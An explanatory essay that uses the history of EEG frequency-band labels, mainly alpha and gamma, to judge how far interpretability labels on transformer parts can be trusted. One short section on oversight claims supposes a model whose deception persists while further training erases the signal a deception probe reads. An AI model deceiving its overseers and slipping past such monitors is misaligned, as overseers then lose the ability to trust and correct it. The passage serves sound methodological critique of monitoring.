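# What neuroscience's frequency bands teach about dividing transformers into functional parts

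## Brain rhythms, transformer internals and what a functional label claims

Brain rhythms, or neural oscillations, are repeating patterns of electrical activity in the nervous system. Neuroscientists sort them by frequency into bands with Greek names, and over about a century they have assigned jobs to these bands. For example, they have assigned inhibition to alpha activity (about 8 to 12 cycles per second, or hertz) and the binding of an object's features into a single percept to gamma activity (above about 30 Hz). A functional label is a statement that a band performs a named job. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, now attach similar labels to parts of transformers, the network design behind current large language models. They divide a model's internal activity by frequency, size or learned feature, and give some of the pieces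 names such as "safety" or "deception". Some researchers offer the label as a reason to trust the model or a monitor that reads it.

Frequency bands in the brain and directions in a transformer have nothing physical in common, but the same reasoning applies to both. In each field, researchers find a pattern, name it, and then have to find out whether the system depends on it in the way the name suggests, and neuroscientists have been doing this for longer.

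### What the electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect there. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, lie parallel to one another, and, as Lopes da Silva explains in *EEG and MEG* (2013), the currents along their length add up when many of them are active together, while the sideways currents cancel. The scalp signal therefore mostly reflects synchronous activity in large populations of neurons, weakened and distorted by tissue and skull. Different combinations of sources inside the head can produce the same scalp voltages, so locating the source requires additional assumptions. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the magnetic fields of much the same currents.

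An electrode inside the brain records the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of many cells near its tip. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) puts this signal at roughly ten times the size of the one recorded at the scalp. It is still hard to interpret, because the same synaptic input can raise or lower the voltage depending on where the electrode sits, and currents from neighbouring synapses partly cancel.

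Researchers compute a power spectrum from either kind of recording, which gives the amount of the signal's variance at each frequency. The method treats the recording as a sum of sine waves and squares the amplitude of each. If a signal consists of a 10 Hz wave with amplitude 2 and a 20 Hz wave with amplitude 1, the ratio of their powers is 4 to 1, so 80 percent of the total power is at 10 Hz. *Analytical methods and experimental approaches for electrophysiological studies of brain oscillations* shows a messier, real spectrum from five minutes of rest, recorded by a sensor over the back of the head. It has a clear alpha peak near 10 Hz on top of a slope where power is highest at the lowest frequencies. That slope is the aperiodic component, the smooth part of the spectrum that no rhythm produces.

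A band can contain power without containing a rhythm. An isolated click, for example, has power at every frequency, and so in every band, but it doesn't repeat. Lopes da Silva therefore reserves the word "oscillation" for cases where the power spectrum has a peak within the band, and notes that researchers often use the word more loosely.

### How the bands got their names and limits

Hans Berger published the first human EEG recordings in 1929. Using electrodes at the front and back of the head, he saw a rhythm of 8 to 12 Hz while the subject sat quietly with closed eyes. He called it alpha because he noticed it first. When his subjects opened their eyes, alpha shrank and was replaced by a smaller, faster activity of 14 to 30 Hz, which became known as beta. The name gamma dates from 1938, when Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews described frequencies of 35 to 45 per second "which might be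 called gamma waves" (quoted in Ahmed and Cash), though they had not yet seen them regularly enough to analyse. Delta (below about 4 Hz) and theta (about 4 to 8 Hz) complete the usual set, whose names don't indicate what mechanism produces each rhythm.

Researchers also drew the bands' limits "without knowledge of neurophysiological mechanisms", in Lopes da Silva's words. Newson and Thiagarajan (2019), in *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders*, trace the practice of dividing the signal into bands to the 1930s and 1940s, when researchers without computers could do little else with it. Most of the 184 studies they reviewed used typical limits for theta and alpha, but the limits of the other bands varied widely, so two papers on "beta" may concern different frequencies.

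The classical bands do not seem to be arbitrary. Factor analysis groups frequencies whose power rises and falls together, without being given band limits in advance, and Lopes da Silva reports that the groups it finds in EEG spectra overlap considerably with the classical bands. It is less clear how stable these groups are. *EEG Bands of Wakeful Rest, Slow-Wave and Rapid-Eye-Movement Sleep* applied the same kind of analysis to rats and found that the divisions changed with the animal's state of vigilance and with the brain region. Varying together also does not establish that the frequencies in a group share a function.

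Newer methods measure rhythmicity directly, by how well the phase of a signal (its position within the cycle) predicts its phase some time later. In *Rhythmicity of neuronal oscillations delineates their cortical and spectral architecture*, Myrov, Siebenhühner and colleagues (2024) found that, across the electrodes of one person, the height of a power peak had practically no correlation with how rhythmic the activity was (0.06 at the alpha peak and −0.001 at the beta peak). In recordings from inside the brains of 64 people, about a third of the electrode contacts showed no rhythm above chance at any frequency. Grouping frequencies by where in the cortex their rhythms occurred gave six clusters, with alpha and beta each divided into several parts.

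In *Universal rhythmic architecture uncovers two modes of neural dynamics*, Karvat, Crespo-García and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far to derive frequency bands from data. They computed the phase consistency of recordings from 848 people and 11 rats, using twelve datasets and several recording techniques. Artificial signals with the same sloping spectrum but random phases gave a nearly flat profile, while the real recordings alternated between "sustained" bands, where oscillations last for several cycles, and "transient" bands, where short bursts dominate. Alpha was sustained, and beta split into a transient lower half and a sustained upper half. The order of the bands held in nearly everyone, though a given frequency could be sustained in one person and transient in another.

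The alternation is well supported, but the names deserve more caution because the procedure assigns them by rule. It calls the dominant peak between 6 and 14 Hz alpha and names the neighbouring bands by their position. By that rule, the 8 Hz rhythm of the rat hippocampus, which the original researchers had called theta, becomes alpha. Karvat and colleagues also propose that sustained bands maintain the brain's current state while transient bands respond to change. In their most direct test, irregular trains of magnetic pulses to the scalp lowered rhythmicity in alpha and upper beta and raised it in lower beta, as the proposal predicts, but the test included only six volunteers. *Functional analysis within latent states* goes further and holds that the usual bands do not correspond to functionally distinct kinds of activity, keeping their names only as shorthand.

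### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In two dimensions, the vector might start at (1, 0). If one layer adds (0, 2) and the next adds (1, −1), later layers receive the total, (2, 1). The total doesn't show which layer added what. In real models, the vector has many more dimensions, such as 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

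Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can draw on. The dot product of the query and a key determines how much of that position's value the head passes on. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two earlier tokens have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 3). The scores are 2 and 0. The second key is longer, but its score is 0 because it is at right angles to the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, giving the first token about 88 percent (leaving out a scaling constant that real models apply). Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which is called rotary encoding.

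Researchers study one part of the stream by projecting vectors onto a subspace, a chosen set of directions. Projecting (3, 4) onto the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (3.5, 3.5). Subtracting the projection from the original vector leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which has no component along the diagonal. This subtraction is the simplest form of ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes.

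There are two standard tools for finding the directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Take the four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Their variance is 4.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so the first component accounts for 90 percent of the total. But the component with the most variance is not necessarily the most important. If the next layer depends only on the difference between the two coordinates, only the second component affects it, even though that component accounts for just 10 percent of the variance.

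Singular value decomposition applies to any matrix, and in interpretability researchers often apply it to a model's weights, where it describes what the matrix would do to any input. Consider the matrix that turns (x, y) into (3y, x). It stretches vertical inputs threefold and lays them on the horizontal axis, and it moves horizontal inputs to the vertical axis at their old length. The numbers 3 and 1 are its singular values, and the paired input and output directions are its singular vectors. A singular-value band is a group of singular vectors with singular values of similar rank. Here too size is a poor guide to importance: if the model only ever feeds this matrix horizontal inputs, the larger singular value never comes into play. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, supply directions in yet another way.)

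PCA and singular value decomposition split any matrix into components, even a matrix of random numbers. Getting a list of parts from either method is therefore no evidence that the system has those parts.

### Five grades of claim

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's residual stream and calls it the French direction. The researcher could be making any of five claims, each stronger than the last.

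1. Presence: the pattern exceeds what a null model yields, a null model being a comparison system or dataset that lacks the supposed mechanism. Activations spread further along this direction than along any direction in a copy of the network with random weights.
2. Readability: someone can recover the information from the pattern. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, tells French from English in texts it has not seen before.
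3. Use: the model itself depends on the pattern. Ablating the direction changes what the model writes.
4. Specificity: the effect falls on the named function. Ablation spoils the model's French and leaves its Spanish and its arithmetic alone, and ablating other directions of similar size does not do the same.
5. Generality: the label holds in new conditions, such as slang, legal French, a further round of training, or a user who is trying to defeat it.

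Neuroscientists have had particular trouble moving from showing that a signal can be read to showing that the brain uses it. In *Decoupling Measurements and Processes*, Van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues argue that the old dispute over whether brain oscillations do anything is ill-defined until the disputants separate whether knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another from whether intervening on the first would change the second. They also distinguish measurements from processes. A local field potential is a recording and has no effect on the brain, but the electric field behind it is a physical process that could have one. Artificial fields of about 0.5 volts per metre can shift the timing of neurons' firing, and slow waves in the cortex generate fields of 1 to 2 volts per metre. They tentatively conclude that the brain's own fields influence its neurons, but leave open whether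 that influence extends to behaviour.

A signal can look readable without being specific. Many psychiatric studies have found differences in band power between patients and healthy controls. But Newson and Thiagarajan found the same dominant change, more power in the slow bands and less in the fast ones, in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder. That pattern therefore does little to help a doctor tell which disorder a patient has.

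An oversight claim is a claim that reading or changing some internal part is enough to tell or ensure how a model behaves. Any such claim needs generality, because the inputs that matter most are the ones nobody has tested. A claim to ensure behaviour by changing a part needs all five grades, plus evidence that the model has no other way to produce the same behaviour.

Monitoring is less clear-cut. A smoke alarm can detect a fire even though smoke doesn't cause fire, and a probe might similarly detect deception by reading a signal that the model never uses. The probe would still need to respond specifically to deception and not to, say, stories about liars. And if the model doesn't use the signal, further training could remove it while leaving the deception in place. Even perfect accuracy on the current model wouldn't rule this out.

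### Three ways a label fails

An epiphenomenon is present in a system but does not help produce the function that people credit to it. Van Bree and colleagues give the example of a locomotive's steam whistle. The engine produces the whistle, but silencing the whistle does not slow the train. Listeners can still learn something about the engine from it. An epiphenomenon may therefore score very well on presence and readability, and only an intervention can show that it does not contribute to the function.

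A method artefact comes from the recording or the analysis. Some brain rhythms have a pointed, sawtooth-like shape. Fourier analysis represents a 10 Hz sawtooth as a sum of sine waves at 10 Hz, 20 Hz, 30 Hz and upwards, so the spectrum shows a peak in the beta band even though the brain has no separate beta rhythm. Experimental design can also create the appearance of a rhythm. If an experimenter plays sounds at a steady rate, each sound evokes a response, and the repeated responses resemble an oscillation. Van Bree and colleagues suggest checking whether the oscillation continues for a cycle or more after the sounds stop, as a true oscillator should. The general remedy for method artefacts is a good null model, because a monitor that relies on an artefact does not measure the mechanism it is named after.

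The third failure is a part that affects the model's behavior but has the wrong label. It is the most awkward of the three because interventions appear to confirm the label. If the direction labeled "French" actually marks accented letters, ablating it will still damage the model's French, and a researcher who runs only that test will accept the label. Testing the direction on Spanish and on French typed without accents would reveal the mistake. Until someone does, a monitor that uses the direction to detect French will miss unaccented French and flag Spanish, and an engineer who edits it will change more than intended.

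### What a transformer allows and a brain does not

The decisive test often can't be done in a living brain. To find out whether a 10 Hz rhythm in the parietal cortex affects attention, an experimenter can impose an artificial 10 Hz field and look for a change in behaviour. A change would show what the artificial field does. Van Bree and colleagues point out that applying this result to the brain's own rhythm assumes that the field and the rhythm have similar strength and patterns, and that they act through the same mechanism.

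Anyone who has a transformer's weights can record every activation exactly, without having to infer sources from signals measured through the skull. They can run the same input twice and change a single number the second time. They can also retrain the model on other data or from a different random initialization, or scramble its weights to get a network with the same architecture that has learned nothing. Outsiders cannot do these things when the developer keeps the weights private. Even with access, an exact intervention may push the model into a state that it never enters on its own.

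In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) apply neuroscience's methods directly to transformers. They treat attention heads the way brain-imaging researchers treat regions of the cortex, an analogy they describe as purely methodological. They use the weights to compute how strongly each head's output feeds into the directions that later heads read, and the model's activity on varied text to compute which heads are active on the same tokens. All heads in a layer receive the same residual stream, which greatly inflates the correlations between them, so they had to correct for this shared input, a confound familiar from brain imaging.

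One of Li and colleagues' tests shows why it helps to compare a trained model with a copy that has random weights. Earlier researchers had used interventions on GPT-2 Small to identify 26 heads, in seven roles, that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Li and colleagues grouped the model's heads by correlated activity alone and checked whether heads with the same role ended up together. The share of heads that fell into the main group for their role was 0.81 to 0.85 in the trained model, but it was 0.70 even in the random copy. On a stricter measure, which also rewards keeping different roles apart, the trained model scored 0.37 to 0.41 and the random copy 0.05, though just shuffling the role names among the heads gave about 0.17. The trained model does have a grouping that the random copy lacks, so the result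 shows presence and goes some way towards showing readability. Li and colleagues offer the groups only as candidates for causal tests, which correlations cannot replace.

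## Alpha: from idling rhythm to inhibition, and the evidence on both sides

Berger's observation that alpha weakens when people open their eyes has held up since the 1930s, but researchers have changed their minds several times about what alpha does. They have interpreted it as the idling of unused cortex, as active inhibition, as a clock that divides perception into moments and, most recently, as a way of coordinating distant brain areas.

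### From idling to inhibition

The idling label goes back to the physiologists Edgar Adrian and Bryan Matthews, who set out in 1934 to test whether Berger's rhythm came from the brain. As Jensen and Bonnefond (2026) recount in *The alpha rhythm*, alpha persisted with the eyes open as long as the subject looked at a uniform field, and shrank when an object appeared at the centre of gaze. Adrian and Matthews concluded that attention to the object, rather than light itself, suppressed the rhythm. Their work led to the view that idle cortex falls into a 10 Hz rhythm by itself. On this view, alpha is an epiphenomenon, useful only as a sign of which areas are resting.

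Memory experiments undermined this view from the late 1990s. Wolfgang Klimesch and his group in Salzburg asked people to hold 5 or 10 items in mind for a short time and found more alpha with 10. A brain that is working harder should idle less. But the visual cortex might have been idle all the same, since remembering a list doesn't require looking at anything. To separate the two readings, a later MEG study showed people distracting visual stimuli, at a moment they could anticipate, while they held items in memory. They did better on trials in which alpha rose just before the distraction, as one would expect if the rise protected the memory. (A person who happened to be concentrating harder might also show both.)

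Jensen and Mazaheri (2010), in *Shaping functional architecture by oscillatory alpha activity*, turned the idea into a theory they called gating by inhibition. They proposed that the brain routes information to the areas a task requires by inhibiting the others, and that alpha reflects this inhibition. They predicted that people would perform best when alpha is strong in the areas the task doesn't need. Klimesch (2012), in *Alpha-band oscillations, attention, and controlled access to stored information*, proposed that alpha has a role in timing as well as inhibition.

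Alpha can fall when people memorise complex spatial layouts, which is an awkward exception to the theory. Jensen (2024), in *Distractor inhibition by alpha oscillations is controlled by an indirect mechanism*, suggests that people use visual areas to hold the layout, so those areas cannot be inhibited. This is plausible, but if a rise in alpha means that an area is inhibited and a fall means that it is in use, the theory can fit any result unless something other than alpha shows which areas the task needs.

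### How inhibition could produce a rhythm

Pulsed inhibition is the proposed explanation for how inhibition could produce the largest rhythm in the human EEG. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire 20 times a second at unrelated moments. Together they produce a steady total of about 200 spikes every 10 milliseconds, which gives no rhythm on the scalp. If inhibitory cells silence them all for half of every 100 milliseconds, the total swings between 200 and 0 ten times a second. The neurons then fire half as much, but the recorded rhythm is far larger. If the inhibitory pulses lasted for nearly the whole cycle, little firing would remain to modulate and the rhythm would shrink again, so even on this account alpha power is not a straightforward measure of inhibition.

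Recordings from animals fit the explanation fairly well. In monkeys, neurons fire less when alpha is strong, and their firing follows its phase. The most detailed mechanism comes from cats. In the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex, inhibitory cells suppress the relay cells about ten times a second. Blocking the electrical junctions between cells there reversibly weakened alpha in both the thalamus and the EEG. Drug studies are less consistent. Jensen and Bonnefond cite studies in which benzodiazepines decreased alpha, had no effect on it, or increased it, although these drugs might be expected to raise alpha because they strengthen the action of the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

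### Attending to one side

Most of the argument about alpha depends on one kind of experiment. Each hemisphere's visual cortex processes the opposite side of space, so an experimenter can have people attend to one side and compare the two hemispheres. Worden and colleagues ran the first EEG version in 2000. A cue indicated which side to attend to, and the stimulus followed one second later. During that second, alpha fell over the hemisphere opposite the attended side and rose over the other, which processes the ignored side. The change began about 400 milliseconds after the cue and peaked just before the stimulus.

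Many groups have replicated the shift. *Attention without Constraint* reports it in people who chose which side to attend to. In *Spatial specificity of alpha oscillations in the human visual system*, participants attended to one of 16 directions, and alpha was tuned to that direction. Stronger tuning was associated with less distraction.

We can therefore infer something about where someone is attending from alpha. To conclude that alpha inhibits processing, we also need evidence that it rises over the hemisphere processing the ignored stimulus before the brain's response to that stimulus weakens, and that the rise causes the weakening.

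### Tests that went against the label

Antonov, Chakravarthi and Andersen (2020), in *Too little, too late, and in the wrong place*, pointed out that earlier studies of this kind had tracked alpha without measuring how the brain processed the distractor. They measured both. Participants watched two streams of letters, one on each side, and a spoken "left" or "right" told them which stream to search for an X. The letters changed four times a second, evoking a brain response at the same rate. This steady-state response grows when a person attends to the stimulus. In a second experiment, the left stream changed six times a second, so the two responses had different frequencies.

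Alpha rose over the "ignored" hemisphere, as in earlier work, but the response to the ignored letters did not fall below its level before the cue in either experiment. Instead, attention enlarged the response to the attended letters, by 100 to 200 percent of its starting level, while alpha changed by only 10 to 30 percent. Antonov and colleagues also compared when each effect reached half its final size:

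| Time after the cue (milliseconds) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state response | 414 | 661 |
| Rate of detecting the X | 445 | 602 |
| Alpha | 633 | 739 |

They concluded that alpha changes because attention has already shifted, and noted that the alpha change Worden reported also began late enough for attention to have shifted first.

The missing suppression is stronger evidence than the timing. In the second experiment, the time gap between the steady-state response and alpha was small enough to be chance. Detection rates are hard to compare with alpha because they are plotted by when a letter appeared, and the brain needs another 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond. Gundlach and colleagues, in a similar experiment published the same year, found that alpha changed first. Antonov and colleagues conjecture that Gundlach's visual cue disturbed the early part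 of the recording, which a spoken cue would not do.

Ole Jensen, who had helped create the inhibition theory, co-wrote the next paper with an unfavourable result. Zhigalov and Jensen (2020), in *Alpha oscillations do not implement gain control in early visual cortex*, showed 18 people a face on one side and a house on the other, both flickering at 60 to 70 Hz, too fast to see or to disturb alpha. Attention shifted alpha by about 10 percent and the response to the flicker by about 5 percent, in opposite directions. If alpha turned down the early visual response, that response should have been weaker on trials with strong alpha, but they found no difference between each person's high-alpha and low-alpha trials.

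People with a larger alpha shift also had a larger shift in the flicker response (a correlation of −0.63). Zhigalov and Jensen warn that this may only reflect differences in recording quality between participants. They traced the flicker response to the primary visual cortex and the alpha shift to an area about 4 centimetres away, around the groove between the parietal and occipital lobes.

In *Cross-modal interaction of human alpha activity does not reflect inhibition*, Brickwedde and colleagues found a pattern that is even harder to reconcile with early suppression. When people expected a sound, and so had reason to ignore what they saw, alpha over the visual cortex increased, and so did the visual response to flicker. They found this first with EEG and again with MEG.

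Other experiments have varied what people know about the distractor. If alpha suppresses distractors, it should rise when people learn where one will appear. Noonan and colleagues (2016) told participants where the distractor would be but not where the target would be, and found no such rise. Studies in which distractors appeared more often in one place have had mixed results, as have several that varied how conspicuous the distractor was.

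### The reply: a gate further along

Jensen accepts that these results rule out alpha as the means by which attention strengthens or weakens responses in early visual cortex. He still proposes that alpha inhibits, but as a gate around the parieto-occipital sulcus that acts after early visual cortex has responded. In his account, the inhibition arises indirectly. A demanding target engages one hemisphere, which raises alpha in the other, so the brain needs no separate command to suppress the distractor.

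The main evidence comes from *Alpha oscillations reflect suppression of distractors with increased perceptual load*, which varied the visibility of targets and distractors separately. Targets that were harder to see raised alpha on the distractor's side, and this rise was associated with less distractor interference in response times. More conspicuous distractors also raised alpha, but that rise did not predict how well people ignored them. An indirect gate would explain why knowing about a distractor in advance so often has no effect. *Occipital Alpha Activity during Stimulus Processing Gates the Information Flow* (Zumer, Scheeringa and colleagues, 2014) had already linked alpha to how much visual information reached the areas that process objects, though it placed that alpha in early visual cortex.

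The reply fits Zhigalov and Jensen's data better than Antonov's. Antonov and colleagues judge that the response they measured to changing letters came mostly from areas that process motion and shape, well after the first stage of vision. A gate before those areas should have weakened the response to the ignored letters, so the gate would have to come after those areas or be on another pathway.

Intervention experiments give the reply some support. Jensen cites studies in which driving alpha in one hemisphere with rhythmic currents or magnetic pulses altered behaviour. In others, people learned to make their alpha stronger in one hemisphere than the other and afterwards favoured one side of space, although other researchers have criticised these training studies. Another experiment used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right frontal eye field, a region that helps direct attention, and participants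 became less able to adjust alpha in the left hemisphere. Jensen reads this as support for indirect control. The result is evidence that attention controls alpha, which Antonov and colleagues would accept, but it does not show whether alpha controls perception.

It is also unclear how strong alpha affects perception. People report faint stimuli less often after a moment of high alpha, perhaps because they see less or because they need more evidence before saying they saw something. Benwell and colleagues used a difficult letter task to separate the two explanations. They found that low alpha went with a stronger sense of having seen the letter but not with more correct answers. If alpha blocked information, accuracy should have been lower when alpha was high. But Michail and colleagues did find an effect on a discrimination task, so neither explanation accounts for all the data.

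### Does alpha's phase set the moments of perception?

A separate claim is that perception depends on when in the alpha cycle a stimulus arrives. If inhibition comes in pulses, a stimulus should be easier to detect between pulses than during one. A bolder version holds that vision takes one snapshot per alpha cycle, so two flashes within the same cycle merge into one. People with slower alpha should then merge flashes that are further apart in time.

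Several early experiments found that detection of faint stimuli depended on the phase of alpha just before the stimuli appeared. A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can make a person see a brief flash without involving the eye, and when alpha is strong, detection of these flashes also varies with alpha's phase.

Replications have been much less supportive. *Rhythms in cognition* (Keitel, Ruzzoli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a journal issue that had invited methodologically sound studies whatever their outcome. Of the 23 that directly tested rhythmic sampling, at alpha or other frequencies, 11 supported it and 12 had null or inconclusive results. Zazio and colleagues, using a task close to one of the early experiments, found clear phase effects. Benwell and colleagues found no phase effects on either accuracy or awareness. Sheldon and Mathewson failed to reproduce the combined effect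 of alpha's phase and power that Mathewson had reported in 2009.

Morrow and Samaha tested the snapshot version with two illusions in which a moving object seems displaced from its true position. If both arise because vision samples motion once per alpha cycle, people who experience one strongly should also experience the other strongly, but the strengths of the two illusions did not correlate. Keitel and colleagues add that the reported effects tend to be small, the frequencies differ from task to task, and many of the studies had too little statistical power.

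Experimenters have also tried to set the phase themselves. In one study, a 10 Hz flicker on one side of the screen and an irregular flicker on the other made detection rise and fall rhythmically. When researchers used light to drive cells in the parietal cortex of ferrets, responses to visual input depended on the phase of the imposed rhythm. An imposed rhythm can therefore affect vision, but the failed replications cast doubt on whether the brain's own alpha, which is weaker and less regular, does the same.

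### Alpha as a means of coordination

The most recent account, *The dual nature of alpha oscillations* (Bertalis, 2026), proposes a different role for phase, in which alpha sets when local areas are excitable and also aligns that timing between areas, so that signals arrive when the receiving area is ready for them. If so, a treatment that changes only alpha power may fail because it leaves the alignment unchanged.

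Some interventional evidence suggests that the frequency matters for communication. In an experiment described in *Resonant hierarchies* (2026), van Kerkoerle and colleagues stimulated the visual cortex electrically. Stimulation at alpha or beta frequencies spread mainly from higher visual areas to lower ones, and stimulation at gamma frequencies spread mainly the other way. But this doesn't show that the alignment of natural alpha improves performance. Waves that travel across the cortex, one of Bertalis's markers of coordination, may also be a method artefact in some recordings. Two stationary sources can produce the same appearance, as the title of *Travelling waves observed in MEG data can be explained by two discrete sources* indicates.

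### How far each label reaches

The existence of alpha is well established, as is the finding that it usually shows where attention is directed. But five of the participants in Antonov's timing analyses showed the shift in reverse and performed like everyone else, so anyone relying on the usual pattern would have misjudged which side they were attending to. *The multidimensional relationship between alpha oscillations and cognition* describes a listening task in which people could select a sound by its pitch. Attention changed an early brain response to the sound without the usual change in alpha.

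In the cat's thalamus, there is evidence of use for the claim that alpha goes with reduced firing, at least in the circuit that produces the rhythm. The evidence that attention uses alpha to suppress distractors in early visual cortex shows only readability, and the claim's best-known proponent has withdrawn it. There is suggestive evidence of use for downstream gating, but nobody has shown specificity by changing alpha at the proposed gate and finding that only the ignored information suffers. Some claim that alpha's phase sets the moments of perception, but researchers dispute whether this effect is present at all. The idea that alpha coordinates activity across networks is still mostly a proposal.

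### Several rhythms in one band

None of these labels applies generally, perhaps partly because "alpha" names a range of frequencies that several rhythms share. The sensorimotor cortex produces its own 10 Hz rhythm, called mu, which weakens when a person moves or feels a touch. When mu is strong, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex produces a weaker muscle response. Jensen takes this as a sign that mu controls the strength of responses, which alpha appears not to do in early visual cortex.

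The relationship between alpha and performance also varies within the visual system. In macaque monkeys, strong alpha went with worse performance in two intermediate visual areas and with better performance in the inferior temporal cortex, which processes objects. Human recordings also suggest that alpha has separate visual and parietal sources, whose roles differ with the task. A scalp electrode picks up a mixture of these sources, so two laboratories can both measure "posterior alpha" but record the sources in different proportions.

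*Resonant hierarchies* suggests why unrelated circuits might oscillate at the same frequency. Signals take time to travel between areas, and cells respond best to inputs at certain rates, so circuits with similar distances and timing demands may develop similar rhythms even if they have different functions. If that is right, any account of what alpha does has to specify the area, the circuit and the task, and evidence from the motor cortex cannot establish what alpha does in the visual cortex.

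## Gamma synchrony as a mechanism for binding and communication

Neuroscientists proposed that gamma coordinates distant neurons well before they proposed the same for alpha, and they have tested the gamma proposal more thoroughly. In one version, cells firing together in the gamma range mark features as belonging to a single object. In the other, gamma determines which brain areas can exchange signals at a given moment.

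### From the binding problem to 40 hertz

Different cells in the visual cortex respond to different features of an object. *Rhythms of human attention and memory* gives the example of a red car, whose shape and colour activate separate neurons. If a green bus is next to it, the cells for red, green, car and bus are all active at once. A list of the active cells doesn't show that the car is the red one. This is the binding problem. According to *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (Besosa, Qin and colleagues, 2026), Peter Milner suggested in 1974 that cells responding to parts of the same figure could solve it by firing in synchrony. The "red" and "car" cells might fire together every 25 milliseconds, for example, and the "green" and "bus" cells about 12 milliseconds later. Timing would then carry information that is missing from the firing rates.

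In *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* (1989), Gray and Singer reported a rhythm that could serve as a mechanism for binding. They recorded from two visual areas of the cat's cortex while bars of light crossed the cells' receptive fields, the patches of the visual field to which the cells respond. When a bar was well aligned, the cells' probability of firing rose and fell about 40 times a second, in step with the local field potential at the same electrode. The oscillation was largest when the bar had the orientation and direction of movement that the nearby cells responded to most strongly. They found no such rhythm in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye, so the cortex seemed to produce it.

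Recordings at one electrode can't demonstrate binding, so the group then compared cells in separate columns of cortex. These cells also synchronised, with no lag on average. The synchrony was stronger when one continuous bar crossed both receptive fields than when the bar was broken, even if the break fell outside both fields. In that case, each receptive field received the same light in both conditions, and only the larger figure differed. Singer and others took this as support for the hypothesis later called binding by synchrony.

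*The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* (Ichim, Barzan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a circuit can produce the rhythm. Excitatory cells fire and activate fast inhibitory cells, which silence the circuit until the inhibition wears off and the excitatory cells fire again. If one cycle takes 25 milliseconds, the circuit runs at 40 Hz. Stronger input makes the excitatory cells recover sooner, which raises the frequency. Experimenters have confirmed the role of the inhibitory cells with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified cells. Gamma strengthened when they activated the inhibitory cells and weakened when they suppressed them.

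Slices of hippocampus in a dish can also produce gamma, although they perceive nothing. A circuit may oscillate simply because of how it is wired, so finding gamma during perception is weak evidence that perception needs it.

### Communication through coherence

In 2005, Pascal Fries extended the idea from perception to communication between brain areas. Gamma's cycle of inhibition, like the pulsed inhibition proposed for alpha, makes neurons easier to excite at some moments than at others. Fries proposed that two areas communicate well when their rhythms line up, so that one area's spikes arrive when the other is excitable. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent the phase relationship between two signals is at a given frequency.

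Suppose a group of neurons in V4, a higher visual area, oscillates at 40 Hz and responds well during only 8 of every 25 milliseconds. Two groups in V1, the primary visual cortex, send it equally strong volleys of spikes at the same rate, through equally strong connections. One group's volleys arrive within the 8 milliseconds, and the other's arrive half a cycle later. V4 responds mainly to the first group. Shifting V4's rhythm by half a cycle would make it respond mainly to the second, so the brain could reroute signals without changing any connections.

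*Cortical layers, rhythms and BOLD signals* describes the best-known supporting evidence, an experiment in which monkeys attended to one of two stimuli while electrodes recorded from a large part of the cortex. The stimuli activated separate groups of neurons in V1 but overlapping groups in V4. The V4 neurons synchronised in the gamma band mainly with the V1 neurons that responded to the attended stimulus, and when the monkeys switched attention, the coherence switched too. Fries's original version assumed that the two areas oscillate with no lag between them, even though signals take time to travel. His 2015 revision allows the receiver to follow the sender with a delay.

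The argument that gamma causes binding or communication has four premises:

1. Gamma occurs whenever the brain binds features or selects a signal.
2. Synchrony follows which features belong together, or which signal the brain has selected.
3. Receiving neurons respond to the timing of their input, and not just to its amount.
4. The alignment produces the binding or the communication, and doesn't merely result from it.

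The attention experiment supports part of this. It shows that coherence varies with selection, but not which came first or whether V4 uses the timing.

### Gamma depends on the stimulus

Binding occurs far more widely than gamma does. In macaque V1, gamma power and coherence vary strongly with the contrast and size of the stimulus. Han, Shapley and Xing (2021) report in *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex* that black surfaces produce a strong gamma peak in macaques while white ones produce a weak peak or none, and that red surfaces produce more gamma than other colours. In mice, bright stimuli are the ones that produce gamma effectively. Part of the mouse's gamma also originates before the cortex, whereas macaque gamma seems to arise in the cortex. A general mechanism for binding should work for white objects as well as black ones, and we might expect evolution to have preserved it across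 species.

*Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations* (Foster and Bartoli, 2022) discusses a particularly direct test by Shirhatti and colleagues, who showed awake macaques striped patterns called gratings, centred on the receptive fields of V1 neurons. They then inserted a thin ring-shaped gap between the pattern's centre and surround, or made the surround differ slightly in orientation, contrast or stripe position. Each change greatly reduced gamma, and larger mismatches reduced it more. Average spiking rose only modestly.

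This effect seems much too sensitive to reflect binding, although a supporter of binding by synchrony could argue that a pattern with a gap in it is less of a single object. The surfaces of real objects are full of small gaps and changes in contrast, and people still see the objects as wholes. Foster and Bartoli instead favour Martin Vinck and Conrado Bosman's proposal that gamma arises when the surround makes the content of a receptive field predictable. Gamma's function, if it has one, would then be to process redundant input efficiently.

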